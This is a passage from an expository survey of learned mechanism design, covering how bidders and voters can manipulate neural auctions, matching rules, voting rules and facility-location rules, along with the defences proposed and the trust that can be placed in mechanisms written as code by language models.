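| 2, exponential | 0.504 | 0.574 | 1.481 | 1.443 |
| 3, exponential | 0.249 | 0.294 | 1.804 | 1.801 |

In the first row, the bidder gains an extra 0.157. Dütting and colleagues measured an average regret below 0.001 for RegretNet in that setting, so influencing the training gained the bidder more than 150 times as much as lying to the finished auction. The seller loses less with three bidders because the rivals' bids keep prices up even when the learned rule is too lenient.

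The seller doesn't always lose. Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, describe a strategy in which the bidder sometimes bids more than its value. Suppose a single buyer's value $v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the buyer is truthful, the seller's best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 and leaves the buyer an average gain of 0.125. The buyer can instead bid

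$$b(v) = \frac{0.25}{1-v} \quad \text{whenever } v < 0.5$$

and its true value otherwise. It then bids 0.25 for an item that is worth nothing to it and 0.33 for one worth 0.25. Given these bids, every reserve price from 0.25 to 0.5 earns the seller the same 0.25, so a tiny further adjustment is enough to make 0.25 the best choice. The buyer now always wins at 0.25 and gains 0.25 on average, twice as much as before. It overpays whenever its value is below 0.25, but the lower price on all its other purchases more than makes up for this.

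According to *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018), if all bidders adopt strategies of this kind, they can recover everything the reserve prices cost them. The seller then gains nothing from learning the reserve prices.

### Limiting one bidder's influence

A simple defence is to set each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' data, so that a bidder can't lower its own reserve by bidding below its value. Nedelec and colleagues point out that this works only if the bidders have similar value distributions. It fails when a dominant buyer has much higher values than everyone else, which is when a well-chosen reserve price matters most.

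In a large market, each bidder has little influence on the price. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* considers a seller who picks the price that would have earned the most on $N$ past bids. If a bidder can change only a fixed number of those bids, the amount they can lower the price shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, at a rate that depends on the distribution of bidders' values.

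McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, proposed to limit influence directly. Differential privacy is a property of randomised procedures that originally served to protect personal data. A mechanism $M$ has it if, for any two lists of reports $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one participant's report and any set $S$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S]$$

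A participant who lies can therefore raise the probability of an outcome they like by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If their utility is always between 0 and 1, they gain at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ on average, or about 0.105 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The limit also applies to groups, but it loosens quickly as the group grows. With the same $\varepsilon$, five bidders who lie together can change the probabilities by up to a factor of $e^{0.5}$, so each could gain up to 0.65 on average.

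This protection requires randomness, which can reduce an auction's revenue. McSherry and Talwar note that raising the price slightly can cut revenue from its maximum to zero, for instance if all buyers have the same value. Differential privacy also limits what a participant can lose by lying, so one with another motive to lie, such as hiding its values from the seller, has little reason to be truthful.

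*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) addresses that last problem by making large lies costly. The seller picks the price at random in a small share of rounds. Suppose this happens in 1% of rounds, with prices spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.3 misses the chance to buy at random prices between the two, which costs it 0.00125 per round on average. A bid of 0.7 costs only 0.00005. If lying can never gain the bidder more than 0.00005 in later rounds, it will bid within 0.1 of its true value.

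To limit those later gains, Huang and colleagues add noise to the seller's running totals of past bids, a technique from differential privacy. Their proof uses a slightly stronger property than ordinary differential privacy, because a lie changes later prices and bidders then respond to those prices with different bids. The proof also assumes that bidders see only their own outcomes, and that they are either impatient or take part in only a small fraction of the rounds. The method learns slowly, since halving the guaranteed loss per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

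Reusche and Della Penna (2021), in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, tried to apply the idea to RegretNet. They trained a new network on each set of bids and then used it to sell to the same bidders, so the seller needed no prior distribution. During training, they limited the size of the regret gradient and added noise to it. To measure regret, they retrained the auction for every possible lie, so their figures include what a bidder gains by influencing the training.

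With five bidders, three items and values of 0 or 1, regret was 0.337 without noise, and the lowest revenue was 1.99. With a noise level of 0.05, regret fell to 0.151 and the lowest revenue to 1.71. At 0.09, regret was 0.198 and the lowest revenue was 1.19. Reusche and Della Penna call these results preliminary, and elsewhere their paper reports a regret of at most 0.033 for the noise level of 0.05. Their algorithm adds no noise to the revenue gradient, which depends on the same bids, so the theoretical limit on how much a bidder can gain by lying doesn't cover the whole procedure.

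The seller can also ask buyers to report their distributions directly. In the model of *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025), each buyer submits a distribution before learning its value and commits to bids that follow that distribution. The seller then chooses the auction, and the design problem is to make reporting its true distribution each buyer's best choice.

### When the value distribution is wrong

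The seller's estimate can also be wrong because of a small sample or a change in the market. In an exactly strategyproof auction, such an error can reduce revenue but gives bidders no reason to misreport their values. For example, a seller that expects a single buyer's value to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 charges 0.5. If the value is actually spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, that price earns 0.083 on average, while a price of 0.3 would earn 0.15.

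A Bayesian incentive compatible auction can lose its guarantee, because the guarantee holds only on average over the other bidders' values. For example, charging the winner half its report makes truthful reporting optimal for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if the rival's values tend to be higher, with distribution function $F(t) = t^2$, a bidder with a value of 0.6 gains 0.108 on average by telling the truth and 0.128 by reporting 0.8. Auctions produced by the conversions of Daskalakis and Weinberg or of Conitzer and colleagues have the same weakness.

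Networks trained for low average regret can also become more manipulable on average when the market changes, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a bidder can gain 0.1 by lying at certain profiles and nothing elsewhere. If those profiles go from 1% of the total to 20%, average regret rises from 0.001 to 0.02. If no profile becomes more than $k$ times as likely as before, average regret can rise at most $k$-fold. There is no such limit for values outside the range in the training data, because training never penalised regret there.

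An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that revenue and incentives can degrade sharply when the bidder population changes. They list robustness to such changes as an open problem, along with protection against bidders who manipulate the training data.

A seller can at least test some assumptions before relying on them. Much of auction theory assumes that a distribution is regular, meaning that Myerson's priority level rises with the value. Kher and Zampetakis (2025), in *Safely Learning Optimal Auctions*, prove that a standard form of test for regularity is impossible, partly because a bump too small to show up in a sample can make a distribution irregular. Their algorithm gives a weaker assurance. It either achieves high revenue compared with the best possible for any regular distribution close to the true one, or outputs a warning that the distribution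 isn't regular. They also provide a test for whether offering all bidders a single price can earn a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

Such a test checks the data it receives, which may be manipulated bids. If a bidder with evenly spread values always bids a hundredth of its value, its bids are also evenly spread, and therefore regular. The bids would pass the test, even though the seller's estimate of the bidder's values would be a hundred times too low.

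### Learned advertising auctions

Sellers of online advertising have the strongest reasons to retrain their auctions. *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Zhang, 2021) describes platforms whose bidders, items and objectives keep changing, which has led researchers towards auctions that adapt continually. These auctions usually learn much less than RegretNet does, because they keep a familiar format, in which the advertisements with the highest scores win, and train only the scoring rule.

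Deep GSP, from researchers at Alibaba, builds on the generalized second-price auction, where each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. A penalty during training encourages scores that rise with the bid. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn Auction Mechanisms via Gradient Descent* (Jeunen, Stavrogiannis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

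Even perfect monotonicity wouldn't make the format strategyproof when there are several positions. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the next one 90, a click is worth 1 to an advertiser, and its two rivals bid 0.8 and 0.2. If the advertiser bids truthfully, it wins the top position at 0.8 per click and gains 20. If it bids 0.7 instead, it wins the second position at 0.2 per click and gains 72.

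Neural Auction, also from Alibaba, builds monotonicity into the network and inverts the scoring rule to find the payment. Jeunen and colleagues still class it as only approximately incentive compatible because of its inputs. Their method, developed at Amazon, is exactly incentive compatible for a single advertising slot. The simplest version multiplies each bid by the predicted probability of a sale, raised to a power $\alpha$, and charges the winner its critical payment.

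In the paper's example, three advertisers value a sale at 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50, and their predicted probabilities of a sale are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.50. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are 0.94, 0.90 and 0.75, so the first advertiser wins. It pays 1.20 per sale, which brings the platform 0.90 per display on average. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the same advertiser wins but pays 1.24 per sale, and average revenue rises to 0.93. Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each advertising opportunity. On data from a real advertising system, the method beat the traditional auctions it was compared with.

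No bid in the current auction can change $\alpha$. But if the platform trains $\alpha$ on the same advertisers' past bids, as it would in practice, they have a reason to shade their bids. The first advertiser, who pays 1.24 for a sale worth 1.25, would have the most to gain from a different $\alpha$. The guarantee also depends on accurate sales predictions, which Jeunen and colleagues call a strong assumption.

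Many advertisers now leave bidding to software that maximises the value it wins while meeting a target return on spending. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) studies such markets, where truthful bidding in each auction may no longer be best. Suppose two displays are each worth 1 to an advertiser, the highest rival bids are 0.4 and 1.5, and the advertiser only requires that total spending not exceed total value. In second-price auctions, truthful bids win only the first display, for 0.4. Bidding 1.6 in both auctions wins both displays for 1.9, which is within the limit of 2, because the surplus of 0.6 on the first display covers the loss of 0.5 on the second. A guarantee for single auctions doesn't rule out this gain because it applies to each auction separately.

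Alibaba's researchers reported in 2021 that the shopping site Taobao was using Neural Auction to sell advertisements. An and Du describe later industrial designs that, like Neural Auction, stay close to the generalized second-price format, which makes them easier to interpret and faster to run. Their February 2026 review still describes the wider family of learned mechanisms as moving toward deployment. Public evidence of learned auctions in everyday use therefore comes mainly from scoring rules for advertisements, not from multi-item networks like RegretNet.

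### Measuring incentives in live auctions

An advertisement often passes through several auctions run by different companies, and the combination may be manipulable even if each auction is strategyproof. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019), by researchers at Facebook, examines this problem. In one example, the reserve price is 50% of the highest bid. If an advertiser bids its true value of 0.8 and its only rival bids 0.3, the reserve is 0.4 and the advertiser pays 0.4. If it had bid 0.5, the reserve would have been 0.25 and it would have paid 0.3.

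Such violations also matter to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. A common way to keep a campaign within its budget is to multiply all its bids by the same factor, which is optimal only if the individual auctions are incentive compatible.

The Facebook researchers measure the gain from misreporting without access to the auction's code. A tester submits bids, observes what it wins and pays, and uses a learning algorithm to choose which misreports to try next. As with RegretNet's gradient search, the measured gain depends on finding the most profitable misreport, but this test covers the whole chain of auctions as an advertiser encounters it.

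*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) addresses a narrower question, for mechanisms in which each participant reports one number. Its tests use queries to distinguish a monotone allocation rule from one that is far from monotone under the distribution of reports. A rule that violates monotonicity at only a few rare profiles could still pass.

Neither kind of test is designed to measure the gain from influencing the next version of the auction. To measure that gain, a tester would have to keep submitting altered bids until the platform retrains, then compare the new prices with those that truthful bids would have produced. If the tester alters only 1% of an advertiser's bids to keep the experiment cheap, the other 99% of that advertiser's training data stays truthful, and the price change may be too small to detect even if shading every bid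 would be very profitable.

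## How manipulable are learned rules that use no payments?

An auction can use its prices to make lying unprofitable. Elections and school admissions usually involve no payments, so a rule can deter a lie only by changing the outcome. Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018) say in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* that mechanism design without money is essentially impossible unless preferences have some structure.

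### Two impossibility theorems

Their reason is a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. Suppose a deterministic rule picks a single outcome from participants' rankings, at least three outcomes can win, and participants may hold any strict ranking. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets their favourite of the outcomes that can win.

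Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two candidates. With more candidates, a rule can still be strategyproof if lotteries are allowed. For example, it can draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate ranked first on it, although this means a candidate whom almost everyone ranks last can win.

The second theorem concerns two-sided matching, where workers and firms rank each other and each gets at most one partner. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner, and no worker and firm both prefer each other to what they got. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that if participants may have any strict preferences and may declare some partners unacceptable, no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is strategyproof for both sides.

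A market with two workers and two firms is enough to show why. Worker 1 prefers firm 1, worker 2 prefers firm 2, firm 1 prefers worker 2 and firm 2 prefers worker 1. One stable matching gives both workers their first choice, and the other gives both firms theirs. If the mechanism picks the workers' favourite, firm 1 can claim that it would accept only worker 2. The only matching that is stable under this report gives firm 1 its first choice. If the mechanism picks the firms' favourite, a worker can misreport in the same way. A lottery between the two matchings gives both sides a reason to misreport.

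Deferred acceptance is stable, and it is strategyproof for the side that makes the proposals. That was enough when Boston adopted it for school assignment, because the schools used fixed priorities rather than reporting preferences. In a labour market both sides report preferences, and the side that receives the proposals can gain by lying.

### Networks that trade stability against truthfulness

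*Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used trained networks to find compromises. The network takes everyone's rankings as input and outputs a probability $g_{wf}$ for each pair of worker $w$ and firm $f$. It gives a pair zero probability if either side declares the other unacceptable, so the mechanism is individually rational.

Measuring regret is less obvious than in an auction, because a ranking doesn't reveal how strongly a worker prefers one firm to another. Ravindranath and colleagues therefore use ordinal strategyproofness, which requires truth to be best for every set of utilities that fits the ranking. This is the case exactly when a truthful report gives the worker at least as high a chance of its top choice as any lie would, at least as high a chance of one of its top two, and so on down the list. Regret is the largest violation of this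 condition:

$$\text{rgt}_w(\succ) = \max_{\succ'_w}\ \max_{f'}\ \sum_{f \succeq_w f'} \big[\,g_{wf}(\succ'_w, \succ_{-w}) - g_{wf}(\succ)\,\big]$$

Here $\succ$ is the list of true rankings and $\succ'_w$ is worker $w$'s false ranking. The second maximum is over every firm $f'$ that the worker finds acceptable, and the sum is over $f'$ and all the firms the worker prefers to it. The definition for firms is the same with the roles reversed.

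Suppose a worker who reports truthfully gets their first, second and third choices with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a lie changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance of the top choice falls by 0.1, but the chance of getting one of the top two rises by 0.2, so regret is at least 0.2. A worker who likes the first two firms almost equally and gets no value from the third gains nearly that much. A worker with utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0 would lose 0.04 from the same lie.

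"Approximately strategyproof" therefore means that, for any $k$, no lie raises a participant's chance of getting one of its $k$ favourites by more than a small amount. Ravindranath and colleagues prove that if utilities run from 0 for being unmatched to at most 1, regret is the most that anyone with this ranking could gain by lying, though many would gain less.

The stability measure needs numbers, so it converts each ranking into evenly spaced scores, such as 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for three acceptable partners and 0 for staying unmatched. If $p_{wf}$ is the worker's score for the firm and $q_{wf}$ the firm's score for the worker, the violation for that pair is

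$$\text{stv}_{wf} = \Big(\sum_{w'} g_{w'f}\,\max\{q_{wf} - q_{w'f},\,0\}\Big) \Big(\sum_{f'} g_{wf'}\,\max\{p_{wf} - p_{wf'},\,0\}\Big)$$

where both sums include the possibility of being unmatched. The first factor is how much the firm would gain on average by replacing worse partners with $w$, and the second is the worker's gain from replacing worse firms with $f$. The product is zero unless both want to switch.

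Random serial dictatorship shows how the measure works. Participants take turns in random order, and each picks its favourite among those still available. The rule is strategyproof, because a report has no effect until the participant's own turn. But in Ravindranath and colleagues' example with three workers and three firms, worker 2 and firm 2 rank each other first and are matched only 75% of the time, since worker 1 may take firm 2 before either gets a turn. The firm loses 1/6 on average and the worker 1/9. The violation is the product of these losses, 1/54 or about 0.019, so it isn't on the same scale as regret.

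Training minimises $\lambda\,\text{stv} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{rgt}$, with both measures averaged over participants and profiles, and each choice of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a different compromise. The markets had four workers and four firms, so each participant had only 120 possible reports and the program could try them all. The regret at each tested profile is therefore exact, which it never is for RegretNet. The method doesn't scale, because with ten firms a worker would have about 40 million possible reports.

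At $\lambda = 0$ the network had almost no regret but was about as unstable as serial dictatorship, and at high $\lambda$ it came close to deferred acceptance. At intermediate values of $\lambda$, networks beat every lottery that picks which rule to run from serial dictatorship, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, a rule that is strategyproof for one side only and not stable. When participants' rankings were mostly independent, some networks were much less manipulable than deferred acceptance and almost as stable. When participants largely agreed about who was best, some were much more stable than serial dictatorship with hardly any more regret.

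Part of the learned networks' advantage over serial dictatorship comes from how stability is scored. Serial dictatorship can match participants with partners they find unacceptable, and Ravindranath and colleagues add these cases to its stability violation. The networks with the least regret avoided such matches but produced less total welfare than serial dictatorship. Low regret alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that matches nobody has zero regret.

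The lead over deferred acceptance is more interesting, but it may be largest in small markets. Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, deferred acceptance becomes strategyproof for both sides as a market grows, which would leave little for a learned rule to improve. Ravindranath's 2025 dissertation, *Differentiable Economics*, continues the work on learned rules with networks that treat participants the same regardless of the order in which they are listed.

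Other researchers have kept strategyproofness exact and let the network choose among unstable rules. *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (2024) trains a form of serial dictatorship to imitate example matchings. With larger numbers of participants, it reproduced the examples more closely than the baselines did. In Sun and Yokoo's *MenuNet* (2026), which is unrelated to the auction network of the same name, a network generates a menu of match probabilities for each participant, and participants choose from their menus in sequence. Some instability is unavoidable, so training controls how it is spread across participants, counting envy and wasted places separately.

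### Where to put a swimming pool

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply if some rankings are impossible. Suppose a town wants to build a swimming pool somewhere along a road, and everyone wants it as close as possible to their favourite spot, or peak. Then nobody can rank both ends of the road above the middle. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

If five people have peaks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, putting the pool at the median, 0.4, is strategyproof. The person at 0.7 can move the median only by reporting a peak below 0.4, which moves the pool further away. The average, 0.46, is manipulable, because the same person could move the pool closer, to 0.52, by reporting 1.

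Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 what all the strategyproof rules for one facility look like, provided the rule respects unanimity (if everyone has the same peak, the facility goes there). Each is a generalised median:

$$f(\tau) = \min_{S}\ \max\Big\{\max_{i \in S} \tau_i,\ a_S\Big\}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is person $i$'s reported peak, and $a_S$ is a number fixed in advance for each group of people $S$, including the empty group. For two people, take $a_S = 1$ for the empty group, 0.5 for each person alone and 0 for both together. With peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, the four maxima are 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so the facility goes to the smallest, 0.5. This rule always picks the median of the two peaks and an imaginary third voter's peak at 0.5.

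With several facilities, each person cares only about the nearest. Running a separate generalised median for each facility is still strategyproof, but other strategyproof rules exist, and no complete description of them was available in 2018. Golowich and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of network. MoulinNet learns the numbers $a_S$, so it is strategyproof whatever its weights. RegretNet-nm, a version of RegretNet without payments, outputs the locations directly and is trained with a penalty on regret.

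The table gives the average distance to the nearest facility for five people with independent, uniformly distributed peaks. The best percentile rule puts each facility at a fixed percentile of the reported peaks. The last column shows the lowest average distance possible if everyone told the truth regardless of incentives.

| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | Regret of RegretNet-nm | Optimum without incentives |
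|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.0003 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0837 | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0708 |
| 3 | 0.0335 | 0.0353 | 0.0376 | 0.0009 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0024 | 0.0083 |

Neither network improved on the percentile rule, which has no regret. With four facilities, the regret of RegretNet-nm's rules is 14% of the average distance, though Golowich and colleagues call the rules "essentially strategy-proof". That figure is the average for the person with the most to gain, and regret is much higher in some profiles. In one with three facilities, a person at 0.06 could get a facility at exactly 0.06 by reporting a peak somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

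The networks were more useful when the problem was less symmetric. With nine people, two of whom counted five times as much as the others, the average weighted distance was 0.041 for RegretNet-nm, 0.043 for MoulinNet and 0.053 for the best simple rule. RegretNet-nm's regret was only 0.0005. Most of the improvement didn't require giving up strategyproofness, because MoulinNet is strategyproof and its average distance was nearly as low as RegretNet-nm's.

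For one distribution with correlated peaks, RegretNet-nm achieved 0.0204 and MoulinNet a worse 0.0232. MoulinNet could in principle have learned the best percentile rule, which achieved 0.0216, so more than half of its gap to RegretNet-nm came from imperfect training rather than the restriction to generalised medians. Facility location has since become a test case for rules that language models write as code.

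### Networks that learn to manipulate votes

Elections with three or more candidates rarely have a structure like the road's, so a voter can sometimes gain by lying. The theorem does not show how often this happens or how hard the lie is to find. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) measured both by training more than 100,000 neural networks to gain by lying in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

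Each network chose one voter's ballot while all other voters were truthful. It received the voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes, and chose a ranking to submit. With six candidates, there are 720 possible rankings. Holliday and colleagues scored the choice by how much it raised the voter's expected utility over a truthful ballot, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

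Under the Borda count, one of the eight voting methods tested, a voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B then beats A by 7 points to 6. If one of the three moves B to last place, A and B tie at 6, and a lottery decides. If that voter's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, the lie raises expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8, a score of 0.2.

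Borda was highly manipulable even by networks that knew only which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. Smaller networks were also enough to exploit Borda than were needed for more resistant methods. An and Du note that some methods for training language models on people's preferences amount to a Borda count. The results for committees don't apply directly to this training, because one person among thousands can almost never change the outcome, but an organised group might.

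Minimax and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest defeat in each cycle (such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and elects whoever is then undefeated. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either method.

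Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, also resisted manipulation by the networks. But its resistance is less secure, because a manipulator who knew every ballot and always found the best lie would gain more against it than against Minimax or Split Cycle. Networks that knew only who would win under truthful voting got 30–40% of that maximum gain against instant runoff, while their gains against the other two rules were close to zero or negative.

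More information didn't always help with manipulation. Knowing the size of each head-to-head victory was hardly more useful than knowing who won, except against Borda and Black's method, which uses Borda when no candidate beats all the others. With six candidates, knowing how many first-place votes each candidate had was enough to manipulate only plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, and perhaps Borda.

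Computational hardness does not protect a method either. Nanson's method repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores. Finding a ballot that elects a chosen candidate under this method is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but networks still learned to gain by manipulating it in two of the three models of voters' preferences.

### Voting rules trained against manipulators

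People designed all eight of these methods. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) instead trained networks to serve as voting rules and found that these picked the candidate with the highest total welfare more often than classical rules did. But a rule can produce high welfare under truthful ballots and still be easy to manipulate. Under a rule that protects the worst-off voter, for example, voters have an incentive to give their favourite the top score and all the others zero.

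In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained a voting network together with a second network that casts ballots for strategic voters. The first was trained to maximise welfare, and the second to maximise each strategic voter's own utility. On average, 20% of voters were strategic and the rest voted truthfully.

Strategic voters gained and welfare fell when the voting network had been trained only on truthful ballots. Training the network jointly with strategic voters reduced the damage, whether those voters knew only their own utilities or everybody's. Li and colleagues then froze the trained rule and let new strategic voters learn to attack it. Those who knew only their own utilities did no better than the voters the rule had trained against. But the rule remained partly exploitable when strategic voters learned who would win under truthful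 voting.

That last result casts some doubt on the others. Voters who knew everybody's utilities could in principle have used the rule to work out who would win if everyone voted truthfully. If being told the winner still helped them, the strategy network had probably missed profitable lies before, and some of the measured resilience may be due to that failure.

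## Are rules written as code by language models easier to trust?

Nobody can find a profitable lie by reading a neural network's weights. Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to write mechanisms as short programs, which a person can read line by line.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes such a search in a system called AlphaEvolve. The system keeps a collection of programs, and an evaluator scores each one. In every round, a language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become starting points for the next round. The search needs no gradients, so the programs can sort, take medians and branch on conditions. But it improves only what the evaluator measures. If the score is revenue from truthful bids, the search tends to produce manipulable auctions for the same reason that RegretNet's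 training does.

### Repairing whatever the model writes

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) let the model write only part of the mechanism. In their single-item auction, people wrote the code that sets the price and measures average revenue over 10,000 simulated auctions. The model wrote the remaining function, which takes the bids and determines who should get the item.

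The model's function may not be monotone, so a winner could lose by raising its bid. A fixing step, also written by hand, raises the winner's price until every higher bid would win too. Guo and colleagues later used the same repair on networks that had failed verification.

The auction is then strategyproof whatever function the model writes, although the code checks possible bids in steps of 0.00001 and could miss a range of losing bids narrower than that. A function scores lower when the repair reduces sales, so the search favours functions that need little repair.

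Liu and colleagues first tested whether the search could rediscover Myerson's priority level for independent bidders. Their instructions already gave the item to the bidder with the highest score, unless both scores were negative, so the model only had to find a formula for the score from the bid and its probability distribution. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, started from a function that always returned zero and reached Myerson's formula after about 200 rounds. Stronger models produced it in one or two rounds and cited Myerson in their explanations, so they had probably reproduced it from their training data. GPT-4o went back to searching step by step when Liu and colleagues deleted the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from its instructions.

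The next problem had no such well-known answer. Four bidders compete for two identical units, and each wants one. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, both winners pay the third-highest bid, but here there is no seller to keep the money. The aim is to return as much of it as possible to the bidders without giving them a reason to lie. Each bidder's refund can therefore depend only on the other three bids, and the model had to write the refund formula.

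The refunds also must not exceed the payments, which takes a more careful fix. Suppose the bids are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the formula sets each bidder's refund at 0.3. The winners pay 0.8 in total, but the refunds come to 1.2. Cutting each refund by 0.1 would balance the budget, but the size of that cut depends on all four bids, so bidders could influence their own refunds. The fixing step instead cuts each bidder's refund by the largest amount that any bid of its own could have caused. If any one of the three highest bidders had bid zero, the payments would have been only 0.4 and the cut 0.2, so each of those three gets a refund of 0.1. The lowest bidder can't reduce the payments, so its refund is cut by only 0.1, to 0.2. The refunds now total 0.5, well below the 0.8 available.

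With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the payments average 0.8. The table shows how much of this each method returned.

| Source of the refund formula | Average total refund |
|---|---|
| Earlier formula derived by hand | 0.494 |
| Language model | 0.584 |
| Language model imitating a trained RegretNet | 0.592 |
| RegretNet itself | 0.625 |

This RegretNet also took only the other bidders' bids as input, and its refunds went through the same repair, so its lead doesn't come from regret. The lead is closer to a measure of how much performance the search lost by using short, readable formulas.

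The last test was an auction with two bidders whose values were correlated. The language model's best auctions earned 0.3857, the same as Myerson's 1981 auction, whether or not the model had a RegretNet to imitate. RegretNet earned 0.3878, but a little regret could explain a lead that small.

### A rule with no measured regret

*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMMech, a system that asks a language model (GPT-4o mini) for programs that place facilities along a line, where everyone wants the nearest facility to be as close as possible. It has no fixing step. LLMMech scores each program by average distance, where lower is better, and adds 1 to the score if the program's measured regret exceeds a chosen threshold. This penalty is larger than any average distance can be. Regret below the threshold does not change the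 score.

The test covers 1,000 profiles, with ten misreports per person in each. Thach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a rule can pass it without being strategyproof. In an extended version, the model also rewrites the instructions for varying the programs whenever progress stalls.

The table shows the extended version's results for five people, one of whom has five times the weight of each of the others. Peaks are uniformly distributed, and the figures are average weighted distances.

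| Facilities | Best simple rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | LLMMech | Regret of LLMMech | Optimum without incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

LLMMech did best or tied for best in every row, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The RegretNet-nm in the table was trained on 1,000 profiles, while the original used 25,000. With two facilities and equal weights, MoulinNet's average distance was 0.104, worse than the 0.084 that Golowich and colleagues had published. In the same setting, LLMMech achieved 0.0837, and the best percentile rule, which is strategyproof, achieved 0.0840.

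Some of LLMMech's best results also come from ignoring incentives. With two facilities and peaks drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, its average distance equals the optimum without incentive constraints to five decimal places. The search apparently returned a rule that minimises distance and takes every report as true. The rule's measured regret of 0.004 is about 18% of the average distance but was evidently below the threshold.

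The rule for two facilities in the table is more interesting, because it had no measured regret and Thach and colleagues printed its code. The model described it as "a hybrid mechanism that combines elements of clustering and optimization", but it is simple. It sorts the people by reported peak and splits them into equal left and right groups, with the extra person going to the right if the number is odd. Within each group, it adds up the weights from left to right and puts a facility at the peak where the running total reaches half of the group's weight.

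Thach and colleagues explain that the rule is strategyproof for these five people because it always chooses the first and fourth peaks from the left, but the code does so only when the heavily weighted person is first or fourth. For example, if that person is at 0.5 and the others are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the code places the facilities at 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0.1 and 0.7. Always choosing the first and fourth peaks would also give an average weighted distance of about 0.083, whereas the published figure is 0.052.

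The code actually puts one facility at the heavy person's peak every time. The rule is still strategyproof in this setting, but for a different reason. The heavy person can't gain by misreporting because they already have a facility at their peak. Anyone else who misreports can only push the other facility further away or move it to the far side of the heavy person, where it is no use to them.

This argument fails when several people have large weights. Thach and colleagues give an example with six people, with weights 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 and peaks at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1. If everyone is truthful, the left half is the three heavy people, whose weights total 15. The running total passes 7.5 at the second person, so one facility goes to 1/13. The right half's weights total 3, and its facility goes to 12/13. The third person, at 10/13, is 2/13 away from it.

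Suppose the third person instead reports a point $z$ between 11/13 and 12/13. This moves them into the right half and the person at 11/13 into the left half. The right half now has weights of 5, 1 and 1, so its first member has more than half of the total weight, and the facility goes to $z$. The left half's facility stays at 1/13. If $z$ is just above 11/13, the third person is only slightly more than 1/13 from a facility, so the lie almost halves their distance.

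Only reports in that range help, and the range covers 1/13 of the line, so ten random misreports would all miss it about 45% of the time. A test on 1,000 such profiles would almost certainly find some regret, but the test that the rule passed never included more than one heavy person.

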